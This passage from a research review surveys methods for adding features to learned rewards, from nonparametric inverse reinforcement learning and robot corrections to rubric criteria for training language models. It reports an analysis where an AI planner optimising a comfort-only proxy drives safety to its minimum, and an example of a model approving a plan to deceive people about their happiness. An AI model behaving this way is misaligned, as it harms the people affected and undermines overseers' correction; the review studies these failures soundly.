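To measure fit, the sampler calculates how probable the expert's actions would be under the proposed reward. That probability depends on the total future reward each action makes possible, so the sampler has to work out the best behaviour again for every proposal.

The result is many samples, each with its own list of composites. Choi and Kim average the reward over these samples when they measure performance. They can't average the lists because the lists have different lengths, so the readable list they publish comes from the most probable sample.

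### An irrelevant colour in the learned reward

Choi and Kim tested the method in objectworld, the grid of coloured objects described earlier, where only two colours affect the true reward. Each atomic feature indicates whether the nearest object of a given colour is closer than a given distance. A grid of 32 by 32 squares with four colours has 128 atomic features.

The new method learned four composites, compared with 21 for FIRL, and its policy also earned more of the true reward. It performed about as well as the method in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popovic and Koltun, 2011), which learns a flexible nonlinear function of the atomic features and produces no list of composites. When the demonstrations included random mistakes, the new method outperformed both.

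The four composites were:

| Composite | Weight |
|---|---|
| Near colour 1 and near colour 2 | 8.61 |
| Near colour 1 and not near colour 2 | −11.53 |
| Near colour 1, not near colour 2, and within 9 squares of colour 3 | −7.29 |
| Not within 9 squares of colour 3 | 0.51 |

The top two composites are exactly the conditions in the true reward. The other two involve a third colour, which has no effect on the true reward. Adding up the weights that apply in each situation shows how much difference this makes:

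| Location | True reward | Learned, within 9 squares of colour 3 | Learned, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near colours 1 and 2 | 1 | 8.61 | 9.12 |
| Near colour 1 only | −2 | −18.82 | −11.02 |
| Near neither condition | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the best behaviour, so the important quantity is the ratio of the penalty to the bonus. The true ratio is 2. The learned ratio is 2.2 (18.82/8.61) within 9 squares of colour 3. Elsewhere, it is 1.3 (11.53/8.61), measured from the baseline of 0.51.

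This could change what a policy does. Suppose a path crosses two penalty squares to reach three bonus squares. Its true value relative to five neutral squares is −4 + 3 = −1, so the agent should not take it. Near colour 3, the learned reward is −37.6 + 25.8 = −11.8 and the agent correctly avoids the path, but away from colour 3 it is −23.1 + 25.8 = 2.8 and the agent wrongly takes it.

Two of the four composites still referred to an irrelevant colour, even though the list was much shorter than FIRL's and easy to read. One reason may be that a skilled expert avoids penalty squares, so the demonstrations contain little evidence about how bad those squares are. Any chance pattern in where the expert went could then affect the estimate.

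*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) objects that FIRL and its successor cover only a limited set of nonlinear rewards. A weighted sum of enough composites can in principle reproduce any function of the atomic features, but the prior gives higher probability to short lists of composites.

Choi and Kim also applied their method to real demonstrations from ten San Francisco taxis, which made 500 trips over a network of 20,531 road segments. The atomic features described the type of road, speed limit, number of lanes, one-way streets and the angle of each turn. The method correctly predicted 48.7% of the route by distance. The next-best method, a Bayesian one that used only the atomic features, predicted 46.9%, and always predicting the shortest path gave 32.9%. The standard errors on the two best results were 0.7 and 0.9 points, so the gain from combining features was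 small and uncertain. Choi and Kim did not run FIRL on the taxi data because it was hard to adapt to trips with different destinations.

The learned list helps explain the small gain. Six of its nine features are single atomic features (one of them negated), such as "hard left turn" and "highway", and only three are combinations. One of these combinations penalises turns on a highway except for soft rights, which drivers make to take an exit ramp.

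The list also shows that drivers preferred primary streets to highways. Choi and Kim attribute this to short trips, which averaged only 2.27 miles. But the model has no feature for trip length and uses the same weights for every destination, so it fitted an effect of short trips as a general dislike of highways, much as the travel model fitted a dislike of flying as a taste for comfort. The model would probably choose the wrong road for a long drive to the airport.

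### What makes each inventory grow

The IBP adds features as customers arrive, so the number of features depends on what the modeller treats as a customer. In the choice model of Görür and colleagues, the customers are the options. With nine celebrities as the options, the expected number of features under the prior is α(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/9), or about 2.8α. A tenth celebrity would raise that number by α/10, but it stays the same whether people compare each pair ten times or a million times.

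In Choi and Kim's 2013 method, the customers are the atomic features and the dishes are the composites. Doubling the expert's list from 64 atomic features to 128 would add about 0.7α to the expected number of composites, while recording another 500 taxi trips would not change it.

More choices or demonstrations can still change the posterior, by supporting a feature that the prior made unlikely or by showing that an existing feature is unnecessary. But the expected number of features under either prior does not grow just because more choices arrive. If a customer developed new concerns over years of purchases while the range of products stayed the same, the prior would not provide for more features to represent them. The growth would have to come from new products, or from an expert adding to the list.

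In these two studies, then, the data only partly set the number of features. The modeller does not fix it, but does decide which kind of data will raise the model's expected number of features.

### Adding types of people instead of features

In Dirichlet process models of reward, the number of reward functions can grow as demonstrations are added. Choi and Kim's 2012 model assigns each demonstration to a reward function. After M demonstrations, the prior probability that the next one is assigned to a new reward function is α/(α + M), where α is the concentration parameter. The set of features is fixed, with six features in a driving simulator and eight in the video game *Mario Bros*.

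The model assumes that each demonstration follows a single reward function, but its input doesn't identify who produced each one. A person who wants different things on different days can therefore count as two types. With three simulated drivers and three demonstrations from each, the model found 3.1 to 3.3 types on average, depending on the prior over weights.

In *Mario Bros*, four players with different styles gave three demonstrations each, and the model found five types. It split the demonstrations of the player who liked killing enemies into two types, which differed mainly in how much they penalized collecting coins. It also grouped one of the coin collector's demonstrations with those of the expert player, who collected coins and killed enemies. Still, it separated the styles much better than a rival method that required a maximum number of types in advance.

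Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) built a faster version of this approach in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* and tested it on a small objectworld with known types. Half of the 20 demonstrations came from an agent that liked red and avoided blue, and half from one with the opposite preferences. After 500 passes, the sampler sorted all 20 correctly into two types. With α = 5, the expected number of types under the prior alone is 8.5, so the data easily outweighed the prior.

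Shorter runs gave too many types. After 300 passes, the sampler had three types when α was from 1 to 5, and four when α was 7 or 10. The number of types expected under the prior rises from 3.6 to 11.3 as α goes from 1 to 10. Run length therefore mattered at least as much here as the choice of α.

The sampler could sort the demonstrations correctly without learning the rewards accurately. Katupilla and Lakshminath scaled the true and learned weights to length one and measured the distance between them. A perfect match would score 0, and unrelated weights would be about 1.41 apart. The average distance was 1.36 for the model with two perfectly sorted types, and 1.19 for a baseline that fitted a single reward to everyone. This measure doesn't support the paper's claim that the relevant weights were accurately recovered.

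In a test with three types, Katupilla and Lakshminath report that the sampler found the right number in all runs but often assigned demonstrations to the wrong type. The grid happened to contain no blue objects, so an agent that liked blue and avoided red could only avoid red, which made it look much like the agent that liked black. Two people with different rewards are indistinguishable if the available options lead them to act the same way. A second grid had all the colours, but the sampler kept three types only briefly before merging two of them.

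A growing number of types can also result from a software fault, as happened in the attempt to speed up the sampler. Each processor updated the weights for its own share of the demonstrations, and the program was then supposed to merge types with nearly identical weights. Small random differences often prevented the merge, so with 16 processors the program reported 16 to 18 types instead of two.

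Rankings can be modelled without features. In *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data*, Zuccato, Vinciotti and Vitelli (2026) sort people into groups with similar tastes. Each group has a typical ranking of the items, and the probability of a member's ranking falls exponentially with its distance from the typical one. A new person joins an existing group or starts a new one, depending on the size of each group and how well its typical ranking fits the person's own.

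The study simulated 100 people in three groups and gave the model only part of each person's ranking of 30 items. The model found the right number of groups in 93% of datasets when given roughly the top eight items, and in 87% when given about 30 comparisons between pairs. The standard alternative, which is to fit models with two to six groups and look for a bend in a plot of the results, was right in 57% and 33% of datasets, respectively. About a quarter of the plots had no clear bend.

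The Dirichlet process model's only advantage was that it chose the number of groups. When Zuccato and colleagues gave the standard model the true number, three, it sorted people just as well. On film ratings from 206 people, the Dirichlet process model found two groups and assigned an average probability of 0.68 to the correct order of two films. A standard model with two groups had the same average.

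The modellers' choices also influenced the number of groups. Zuccato and colleagues warn that the posterior often has too many groups, especially when the concentration parameter is large. They set this parameter by hand, to 0.025 for the simulations and 0.007 for the films. With those settings, the prior mean is only 1.1 groups for 100 people and 1.04 for 206. They also estimated the final number from how often each pair of people were assigned to the same group, rather than reading it directly from the posterior.

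### How people form new features

All of these models treat a person's features as already existing. Psychologists have used the IBP to study where such features come from. Austerweil and Griffiths (2011), in *A rational model of the effects of distributional information on feature learning*, argue that people form features based on how the parts of objects occur together. A person has no reason to tell apart parts that always appear together, but it makes sense to treat parts that vary independently as separate features.

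The model takes images as pixels and searches for a set of features that can reproduce them. Each image is a customer in the IBP. Its prior favours a small number of features, while the need to reproduce the images pushes the number up.

Austerweil and Griffiths drew six parts and made images by combining three at a time, which gives 20 possible combinations. One set of 16 images contained four copies each of four combinations. The other set contained the same four combinations and twelve others, once each, so the parts varied almost independently. Every part appeared equally often in both sets. The model learned four features from the first set, each a whole three-part combination, and learned the six individual parts from the second.

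They then showed each of 28 students one of the two sets, with a story about a Mars rover finding the images on a cave wall. The students rated how likely the rover was to find various other images. Those who had seen the varied set rated new combinations of the parts about the same as familiar ones. Those who had seen the four repeated combinations rated new ones much lower. The model predicted this pattern, while two simpler models based on overall similarity wrongly predicted that students who saw the varied set would also favour familiar images.

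The effect appeared again with different combinations, three-dimensional grey images, and facts about imaginary animals instead of pictures, so it is unlikely to have depended on a few particular drawings.

Although the experiments measured what people expected to see rather than what they wanted, they suggest that two people can use different features because they have seen different examples. Someone who has only taken cheap, cramped flights might think of "budget flight" as a single feature, while a frequent flyer would judge price and legroom separately. A reward model with one fixed inventory could then misinterpret one person's choices.

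People also recognise a feature when it moves or changes size, which the original model can't do. *Learning invariant features using the Transformed Indian Buffet Process* (Austerweil and Griffiths, 2010) allows features to change in this way, but it is then ambiguous whether two parts of an object are one feature in two positions or two separate features. *Constructing flexible feature representations using nonparametric Bayesian inference* (Austerweil, 2012) gives the example of a made-up object called a "dax", which consists of two vertical bars. A new object counts as a dax only if the learner has treated the bars as separate features. Austerweil hypothesises that people choose the simplest description that fits the object, the other objects around it and what they already know.

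*A nonparametric Bayesian framework for constructing flexible feature representations* (2013) extends the work to learning over time. The original model gives the same answer whatever the order of the objects, because the IBP is exchangeable. But the order in which people see objects affects the features they form. The 2013 paper captures one such effect with a model that learns features incrementally.

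## Adding features when people show that one is missing

The models in the last two sections add a feature when it improves the fit enough to outweigh the prior, and nobody has to know what the feature means. On the second view, a model should add a feature only when a person's behaviour or words show that one is missing, and a person should say what the missing feature is.

### What optimisation does to omitted attributes

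*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the world as a set of L attributes, such as comfort and safety. A person's utility rises with each attribute. The agent receives a proxy reward that rises with only J of them, where J is smaller than L, and does not depend on the others. The attributes draw on a shared resource, so the agent cannot raise them all forever. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

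They prove in their first theorem that if the agent's optimisation converges to a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The agent could lower it slightly and spend the freed resource on an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so the optimisation would not have converged.

Suppose a rail company divides a budget of 100 between comfort (x) and safety (y). The passengers' utility is √x + √y, so each additional unit spent on either one adds less utility than the last. The company starts with 20 on comfort and 80 on safety, then puts an AI planner in charge of the budget and rewards it only for comfort.

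| Comfort | Safety | Proxy (√x) | True utility (√x + √y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

As the planner shifts funding to comfort, the proxy keeps rising. The passengers benefit at first, because comfort was underfunded. Past an even split, further shifts harm them, and once comfort passes 80, they are worse off than before the planner took over.

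Under the theorem, the final state can still be good. If regulators require the company to spend at least 40 on safety, the planner stops at 60 and 40, and utility is 14.07, higher than at the start. A second theorem covers the cases where utility ends up arbitrarily low. Roughly, this requires that any large enough change to the world lead to an impossible or undesirable state, and that at least one omitted attribute have a low enough minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Optimising a proxy made of any two of the four eventually leaves the designers worse off.

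This is a strong argument that gaps are dangerous, but a weaker one for adding features. The theorem holds for any J below L, so optimizing a proxy with nine of ten attributes still drives the tenth to its minimum. The model also assumes that people value everything in the proxy, so it has no spurious features and cannot show any harm from adding them. Finally, it assumes that all the attributes compete for resources. In reality, an agent may have no reason to reduce an attribute when doing so frees no resources for those in the proxy.

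### A proxy that people keep updating

One of the paper's remedies is to make the agent hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. But the rail planner could do nothing under this rule, because the company has already spent its whole budget. It is also hard to make an agent leave a large and unknown set of attributes alone.

The other remedy is for a person to check the state of the world at regular intervals and either replace the proxy or switch the agent off. In the worst case this doesn't help, because an agent could destroy a lot of safety for a tiny gain in comfort before the first check. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which gives up an omitted attribute only as far as doing so raises the proxy's value.

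The person should then fill the proxy with the attributes that have the highest "sensitivity", meaning the utility gained per unit of resource. At the company's starting point, another unit of spending adds about 0.11 to utility if it goes to comfort and 0.06 if it goes to safety, so comfort is the right proxy. The two gains are equal at 50 and 50, where the person should switch the planner off. If the planner has already overshot, the person can make safety the proxy instead. This works only if the agent changes the world slowly compared with the time between checks and doesn't interfere with the updates.

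Combining the remedies gives the best result. If the proxy always contains the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds the rest constant, the world converges to the best feasible state.

The proxy has a maximum size throughout, and the person swaps attributes in and out as circumstances change, so the result supports revising the list more than lengthening it. The result also assumes that the person knows which attributes matter most at each check.

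### Teaching a robot the missing feature

Roboticists built a practical version of this idea around 2020, in which a person's correction starts the update. The method is Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), from Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*. It uses the teaching motions described earlier, in which a person moves the robot's arm away from a laptop. The full procedure is as follows:

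1. The robot follows the path that scores best under its current reward, and the person pushes the arm to change the path.
2. The robot estimates how well its existing features can explain the push. If they explain it well, the robot adjusts their weights and carries on.
3. If they explain it badly, the robot asks for several "feature traces". For each one, the person starts where the missing feature is strongest, such as directly above the laptop, and moves the arm to where it is absent.
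4. The robot trains a small neural network that gives every position a feature value. The value should fall along each trace. All the starting points should have about the same value, and so should all the end points.
5. The new feature joins the inventory with a weight of zero. The robot goes back to the push that it could not explain, uses it to update the weight, and plans a new path.

Step 4 uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with feature values in place of rewards. Any two positions on a trace count as a comparison, so a trace with 31 positions provides 465 comparisons. Ten such traces provide 4,650, plus 90 from matching up the starts and ends. For most features, the person doesn't have to assign any numbers. Traces also cover places that a good demonstration avoids, such as the space above the laptop.

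An expert taught six features to a real robot arm with seven joints. Distance from the table and distance from the laptop needed only four traces each. For a more complicated feature, which penalised moving above or between two objects, the expert also had to rate how strongly the feature was present at the start and end of some traces. The learned version of this feature had the right general shape but lost the detail. The network also learned poorly when its input included both positions and orientations, because of spurious correlations between them, so the researchers had to give it one or the other. A feature can therefore pick up irrelevant patterns even when a person teaches it deliberately.

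Bobu and colleagues then tested whether the new features led to better rewards. In three tasks, the robot had two features, one of them irrelevant, and lacked a third that mattered. They compared FERL with a deep IRL method that had the same two features and learned the rest from full demonstrations. They measured how far each learned reward was from the true one at 10,000 positions, many of them far from the training data. FERL's reward was closer no matter how much data the two methods received.

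Twelve volunteers then taught three features with ten traces each, dragging a simulated arm with a mouse because of the pandemic. Their features had much smaller errors than an untrained network's. The difference from an expert's features was not statistically significant (p = 0.096), although a study this small could easily miss a real difference. Rewards that used one volunteer-taught feature beat deep IRL, even though deep IRL had an expert's demonstrations on the physical arm.

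The advantage disappeared when the volunteers' features had to make up the whole reward. In their longer 2022 paper, Bobu and colleagues built rewards from one, two or three such features and found no reliable improvement over deep IRL. They suspect the mouse interface was the cause, since distances in three dimensions are hard to judge on a flat screen. But the result also suggests that a method for adding one missing feature may not be a good way to build an inventory from nothing.

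All the volunteers had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. A user at home would have to identify the missing feature alone. Someone who wants the robot to move more "comfortably" might not know where to start a trace.

### How the robot detects a gap

The whole procedure depends on step 2, the test for a missing feature, which comes from the 2020 study by Bobu and colleagues. It uses the confidence parameter β from the earlier coffee cup example. β multiplies the reward in the choice formula, so the probability of a path is proportional to e^(β·r). If β is zero, the person moves at random, and if it is very large, they almost always choose the best path. Most methods fix β in advance, but this one estimates it from the person's behaviour. If the person looks erratic under every possible weighting of the known features, the list is probably missing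 a feature.

The robot needs a quick estimate when someone pushes it. It compares the strength of the push, u, with the weakest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, u*:

β = c / (u² − u*²)

Here c is a constant, which we can set to 1. Suppose the robot's only feature is height above the table, and the person pushes with a strength of 5. If they push almost straight down, a push of 4.9 might have lowered the arm just as far, so β is 1/(25 − 24), or about 1. If they are mainly turning the cup upright and lower the arm slightly by accident, a push of 1 might have lowered it just as far, so β is 1/(25 − 1), or about 0.04.

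In a test with twelve people, β was significantly higher when the robot had the feature that they were correcting. Another twelve people corrected the robot while it was learning. When the feature was missing, a robot that learned less from low-β pushes ended up closer to the intended behaviour than one that learned equally from every push, but there was no significant difference when the feature was present. The participants noticed fewer unwanted changes but didn't rate the robot as better at completing the task, which is not surprising because it still had no way to learn what they wanted. FERL lets the robot learn this by asking people.

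### Noise that looks like a gap, and gaps that look like noise

A low β can mean that a feature is missing or that the person is clumsy. In one of the 2020 tests, twelve people guided the arm around a laptop, and the robot had a feature for distance from the laptop. The estimate of β peaked at around 100 for one good demonstration, but at around 1 for all twelve together, because two people had come too close to the laptop. The robot still identified the right feature, but a detector with its threshold set at 10 would have wrongly flagged a missing feature. FERL, as published, would then collect traces and add a feature, since it has no step for the person to say that nothing is missing.

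In another case, it is harder to tell whether the robot was missing a feature. The robot had a feature that added up the cup's distance from the table at every point on the path. The best path under this feature drops to the table immediately and then moves along just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually instead, so a single demonstration did not show clearly which feature mattered, though twelve together pointed to the right one. Bobu and colleagues treat the difference as noise. But people may have preferred a smooth descent, in which case the robot would have been missing a feature.

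The opposite mistake is to treat a real gap as noise. This happens when the known features explain a person's input fairly well by coincidence, as when keeping the robot away from the person's body also kept it away from the laptop. Bobu and colleagues warn that this mistake becomes more likely as the robot can represent more possible goals. That is a problem for any method that waits for evidence of a gap, because each feature it adds gives the robot another way to explain the next correction wrongly. Bobu and colleagues expect that only much more, and more varied, human input would expose the gap.

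### A reward without a list did better

If people have to supply a lot of input anyway, the robot could skip the features and learn the reward directly. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, did this with neural networks that map the robot's state to a reward. Their method generates slightly distorted copies of each path a person demonstrates or corrects, then trains the networks to score the person's version higher than the copies.

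The experiment compared the method with FERL and with Coactive, which never adds features. Ten simulated people taught a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying near a table, avoiding a laptop or keeping a cup upright, so each reward had two relevant features. The robot started with both features, only the distance to the goal, or neither. Every method received one demonstration and 19 corrections, and FERL also received ten traces for each missing feature.

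| Features the robot had | Direct learning compared with FERL | Direct learning compared with Coactive |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Similar on one task, worse on two | Similar on two tasks, worse on one |
| Goal only | Better on all three | Better on two, no significant difference on one |
| Neither | Better on all three | Better on all three |

Direct learning beat FERL in all six comparisons where a feature was missing, the situation FERL was designed for. It also used less human input, because FERL's feature traces did not count towards the 20 interactions.

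This seems to contradict the earlier result, in which FERL beat a reward learned without a complete feature list, but the two studies tested different direct methods and used different measures. The deep IRL method learned only from demonstrations, while Mehta and Losey's also learned from corrections as they arrived. Mehta and Losey scored the path the robot finally chose for the task, while the main FERL comparison checked the reward across the arm's whole range of movement. A reward can be accurate near the paths people have taught and wrong elsewhere. Neither study settles which approach would work better in a new kitchen.

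The comparison weakens the claim that robots need people to name their missing features, but it doesn't show that the inventory is unimportant. Direct learning can only use what is in the robot's state. A network could learn to avoid the laptop because its position was in the data.

### Features proposed by language models

More recent work has looked for easier ways to communicate what is missing. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) extends feature traces to changes in the scene, so a person can move an object instead of the robot's arm. Where they stop can also show how much they value the preference relative to the effort of moving things. *QuickLAP* (2025) combines a physical correction, which shows precisely what to change, with a spoken or written explanation of why. It uses both to infer the weights of existing features rather than to add new ones.

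Language can also supply the feature itself. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, people use language to say which features matter and demonstrations to show how much they matter. When someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", as in the earlier example, a language model (GPT-4o in the experiments) can add a laptop feature. It can also broaden that feature to all electronics and remove features that no longer matter. It adds a feature only if it judges that the current ones don't already cover the complaint.

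The paper compares this method with ALGAE, an earlier one that can only add features. Scores run from 0 for the worst possible behaviour to 1 for the best. In a simple navigation task, ALGAE scored 1.00 when the robot only needed a new feature, 0.95 when it only needed to drop an irrelevant one, and 0.59 when it needed to broaden one it already had. In these small tests, then, an overly narrow feature lowered the score much more than an irrelevant one. The full method also did better than starting with an exhaustive list of features and having the language model cross out the irrelevant ones, which supports waiting for a complaint before adding a feature.

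The language model here replaces both β and the feature traces. That makes teaching far easier, but the quality of the inventory depends on how accurately the model infers what people mean. For example, a user who complains about a laptop may not care about a calculator. The model may also remove a feature the user still cares about because the latest complaint was unrelated to it.

In a 2024 talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Anca Dragan, a co-author of the FERL papers who had since moved to AI safety at Google DeepMind, discussed what language models change. Dragan used to worry that a robot told to clean a room would not recognize that it should leave a house of cards alone. A language model can predict that people would want the cards left alone, but that prediction is not automatically part of the reward. Developers also could not rely on asking the model,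 because its answers were inconsistent. In one of Dragan's examples, a model that had to explain its answer rejected a plan to make people falsely believe they were happy, but it approved the same plan when it only had to answer yes or no.

Dragan also described missing features that corrections cannot reveal in time. If a harmful feature never comes up in training, nobody penalises it, and it may then lie on the best route to the goal once the system is in use. The standard example is a robot that first encounters lava after training has ended. People can correct a robot only after seeing it do something wrong, so a method that waits for corrections will miss such a feature until the robot reaches it. A language model could suggest the feature beforehand, and Merker and colleagues allow for this by accepting a list of candidate features that a language model generates from a task description.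 But the list then grows based on a model's prediction that a feature will matter, before any person has shown that it does.

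## Adding criteria while a language model is being trained

A language model can also add features to another language model's reward by writing new rubric criteria during training, without waiting for a person to complain.

### Rubric rewards, and why fixed ones go stale

A training rubric usually belongs to a single question. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to plan a trip, and the rubric has three yes-or-no criteria:

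| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Gives the total price | +5 |
| Includes at least one train | +3 |
| Invents a departure time | −4 |

A second language model, the grader, checks the answer against each criterion. The score is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total positive weight. An answer that gives the price, leaves out trains and invents a departure time scores (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125. The score is still a weighted sum of features, but people or language models write the features and weights instead of inferring them from choices.

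Training often uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The language model writes several answers to the same question, and each update makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The update depends only on score differences within the group, which GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If a criterion rewards giving the total price and every answer does so, the criterion adds the same amount to every score, and deleting it would leave the update unchanged. Researchers call such a criterion saturated.

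Fixed criteria can saturate quickly. In *DRACO*, Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained an AI agent against 21 fixed criteria, and its pass rate reached the mid-90s within about 25 of the 100 training steps. After that, better and worse attempts rarely received different scores.

A fixed rubric can also miss things its writers didn't anticipate. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, where the only criterion is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant remark about acids gets the same full marks as one that adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide.

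### How OnlineRubrics writes new criteria

The method of Rezaei and colleagues, OnlineRubrics, looks for such gaps at every training step:

1. The current policy answers a question eight times, and so does a control policy. The control is either the model as it was before training or the policy from the previous step.
2. Another language model, o3-mini, compares the answers in pairs, one from each policy. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria with positive weights. Its instructions tell it to look for signs of gaming and to base every criterion on one of the two answers, not on its own knowledge.
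3. A language model merges criteria that overlap, which leaves about eight.
4. The grader, GPT-4.1-mini, scores the current policy's answers on the original and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on two sets of questions with human-written rubrics. The everyday questions averaged 10.4 criteria each, and the science and maths questions averaged 18.0. The table shows results for the version that uses the previous step's policy as the control, and for a variant in which the extractor sees one answer at a time instead of a pair.

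| Test | Untrained | Human rubrics only | Plus criteria from single answers | Plus criteria from pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, win rate | 30.0 | 46.4 | 48.1 | 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 28.2 | 28.0 | 29.4 | 30.4 |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 50.0 | 52.4 | 51.1 | 56.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science), accuracy | 34.7 | 36.2 | 33.6 | 38.1 |
| GSM8K (school maths), accuracy | 79.2 | 79.9 | 78.3 | 80.5 |

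The paper's headline gain of "up to 8%" is the rise in the AlpacaEval win rate from 46.4 to 55.0. AlpacaEval uses a language model as the judge, and such judges tend to favour long answers. The gain shrinks to 2.4 points when the win rate is adjusted for length, so much of it probably reflects longer answers. The gains on the other three tests range from 0.6 to 4.1 points.

Adding criteria did not always help, and the source of the new criteria mattered more than having extra ones. Criteria drawn from single answers lowered GPQA accuracy below the untrained model's. Adding the same general requirements to every question reduced the AlpacaEval win rate from 46.4 to 44.4.

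Eight new criteria added to a list of 18 can account for a large share of the total points. In one example, the human rubric for a chemistry question has 51 points available, and the extractor added 13 criteria worth another 43. An answer that met every human criterion and none of the new ones would score 54%.

### Whether the criteria accumulate

The algorithm published by Rezaei and colleagues empties the set of new criteria at every step and rebuilds it on top of the human rubric. Training covered each question three times, so a question with ten human criteria would have about 18 criteria each time, rather than growing from 18 to 26 to 34. Rezaei and colleagues nevertheless write that their method tends to expand rubrics over time, and *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes it as having an "accumulating rubric pool".

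The distinction affects how to read a later result. Ding and colleagues used OnlineRubrics as a baseline for training a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions. The model earned 8% of the available points on the main test, down from 22% before training. But their training covered each question only once, so a separate pool of criteria for each question would never have been reused. If they shared one pool across questions, the grader would have applied criteria about one patient's case to another's, and the result would tell us little about the published method. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the same baseline scored 37.7%, close to the 38.3% from training on fixed rubrics written by physicians.

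### A bound on the harm from missing criteria

The theoretical case for adding criteria is Proposition 1 of Rezaei and colleagues. It assumes that there is a complete list of true criteria, and that the rubric contains some of them with the correct weights. Call the true reward U and the rubric's reward R. Training follows the gradient, which is the direction of change in the policy's parameters that raises the reward fastest. The proposition limits how far the rubric's gradient can be from the true one:

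size of gradient error ≤ G × W

W is the sum of the absolute values of the missing criteria's weights. G measures how much the probabilities of the policy's answers change when the policy's parameters change.

The gradient error is an average, over answers, of the gradient of the answer's log-probability multiplied by U − R. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this average is at most G times the root mean square of U − R. Since U − R is the total weight of the missing criteria that an answer meets, its size is at most W, so the gradient error is at most GW. This bound could be halved, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect the gradient, and a quantity that varies within a range of width W has a standard deviation of at most W/2.

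Suppose the rubric lacks two criteria, with weights of 6 and 4. The total missing weight, W, is 10, and adding the first criterion reduces it to 4. By this argument, every added criterion helps.

However, the proof assumes that every added criterion is on the true list. If the extractor adds a false criterion with weight v, the rubric rewards something that the true reward doesn't, and W rises by |v|. Adding the real criterion of weight 6 along with a false one of weight 8 raises W from 10 to 12, which is worse than adding nothing. Adding criteria tightens the bound only if the real weight added is greater than the false weight.

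Adding a real criterion tightens the bound only if its assigned weight has the correct sign and is less than twice the true weight. If the true weight is 2 and the extractor assigns 5, the remaining error is 3, compared with 2 if the criterion is left out.

The bound describes the worst case, so tightening it doesn't guarantee a smaller error. Suppose the two missing criteria are "explains in detail" (+5) and "rambles" (−5), and every answer that does one also does the other. They cancel, so leaving both out causes no error. Adding only the first cuts W from 10 to 5, but the rubric then scores every rambling answer 5 points too high.

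The reverse can also happen. One figure in the paper, probably by mistake, lists five criteria about protecting neurons, worth 18 points, next to the chemistry question. If such criteria got into training, they would raise W by 18 but do no harm, since no chemistry answer would meet them and they would cancel within the group. False criteria are dangerous when some answers meet them and others don't, and the extractor looks for such differences.

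Rezaei and colleagues offer indirect evidence that enough of their new criteria were real. Scores on held-out questions, graded only on human criteria, rose from 61.0 to 63.2 for everyday questions and from 39.2 to 41.5 for science and maths. Those scores don't measure any habits the policy may have learned that the human rubrics don't cover.

*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) describes a way to test a criterion before using it. In its example, a question asks which of 21, 27, 29 and 33 is prime, and the proposed criterion requires at least two separate reasoning steps. The method first takes an answer with two steps and edits it to break the criterion. A language model prefers the original, but only because the edit removed the whole explanation. The method then takes an answer that explains the choice in one step and splits the explanation into two. The language model rates both versions as equally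 good, so the method rejects the criterion, which it would have accepted based on the first comparison alone.

### Replacing criteria that every answer meets

*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces saturated criteria instead of adding to the list. Its policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, writes eight video scripts for each request. If all eight get full marks on a criterion, another language model can replace that criterion with one that checks for a remaining difference among them. It replaces up to three criteria at a time. The grader then rescores the same scripts before the policy updates. The number of criteria and the maximum marks for each stay the same. *RARE* also keeps criteria that every script fails, because they may test something the policy still has to learn.

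In one case, all eight scripts included every element the user had asked for. The replacement criterion was whether the ending explained the earlier clues. One script kept full marks, but another got zero because it left the supernatural events unexplained after revealing that the ghost was a fear of failure.

Tian and colleagues graded the final policies on twelve fixed measures, for a total of up to 100. Policies trained with a fixed rubric for each request averaged 72.0. Those trained with the replacement method averaged 75.8 when the criteria targeted flaws in the scripts and 74.0 when they targeted desirable qualities. Five doctoral students also compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which method had produced each script. Most of the students preferred the replacement method in 38 pairs and the fixed rubrics in 13.

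The study also tested a rival method that keeps all the original criteria and adds a pool of up to five changing ones. It scored 70.4, below the fixed rubrics. This result favours replacing criteria over adding to them, although Tian and colleagues had to adapt the rival method to their task.

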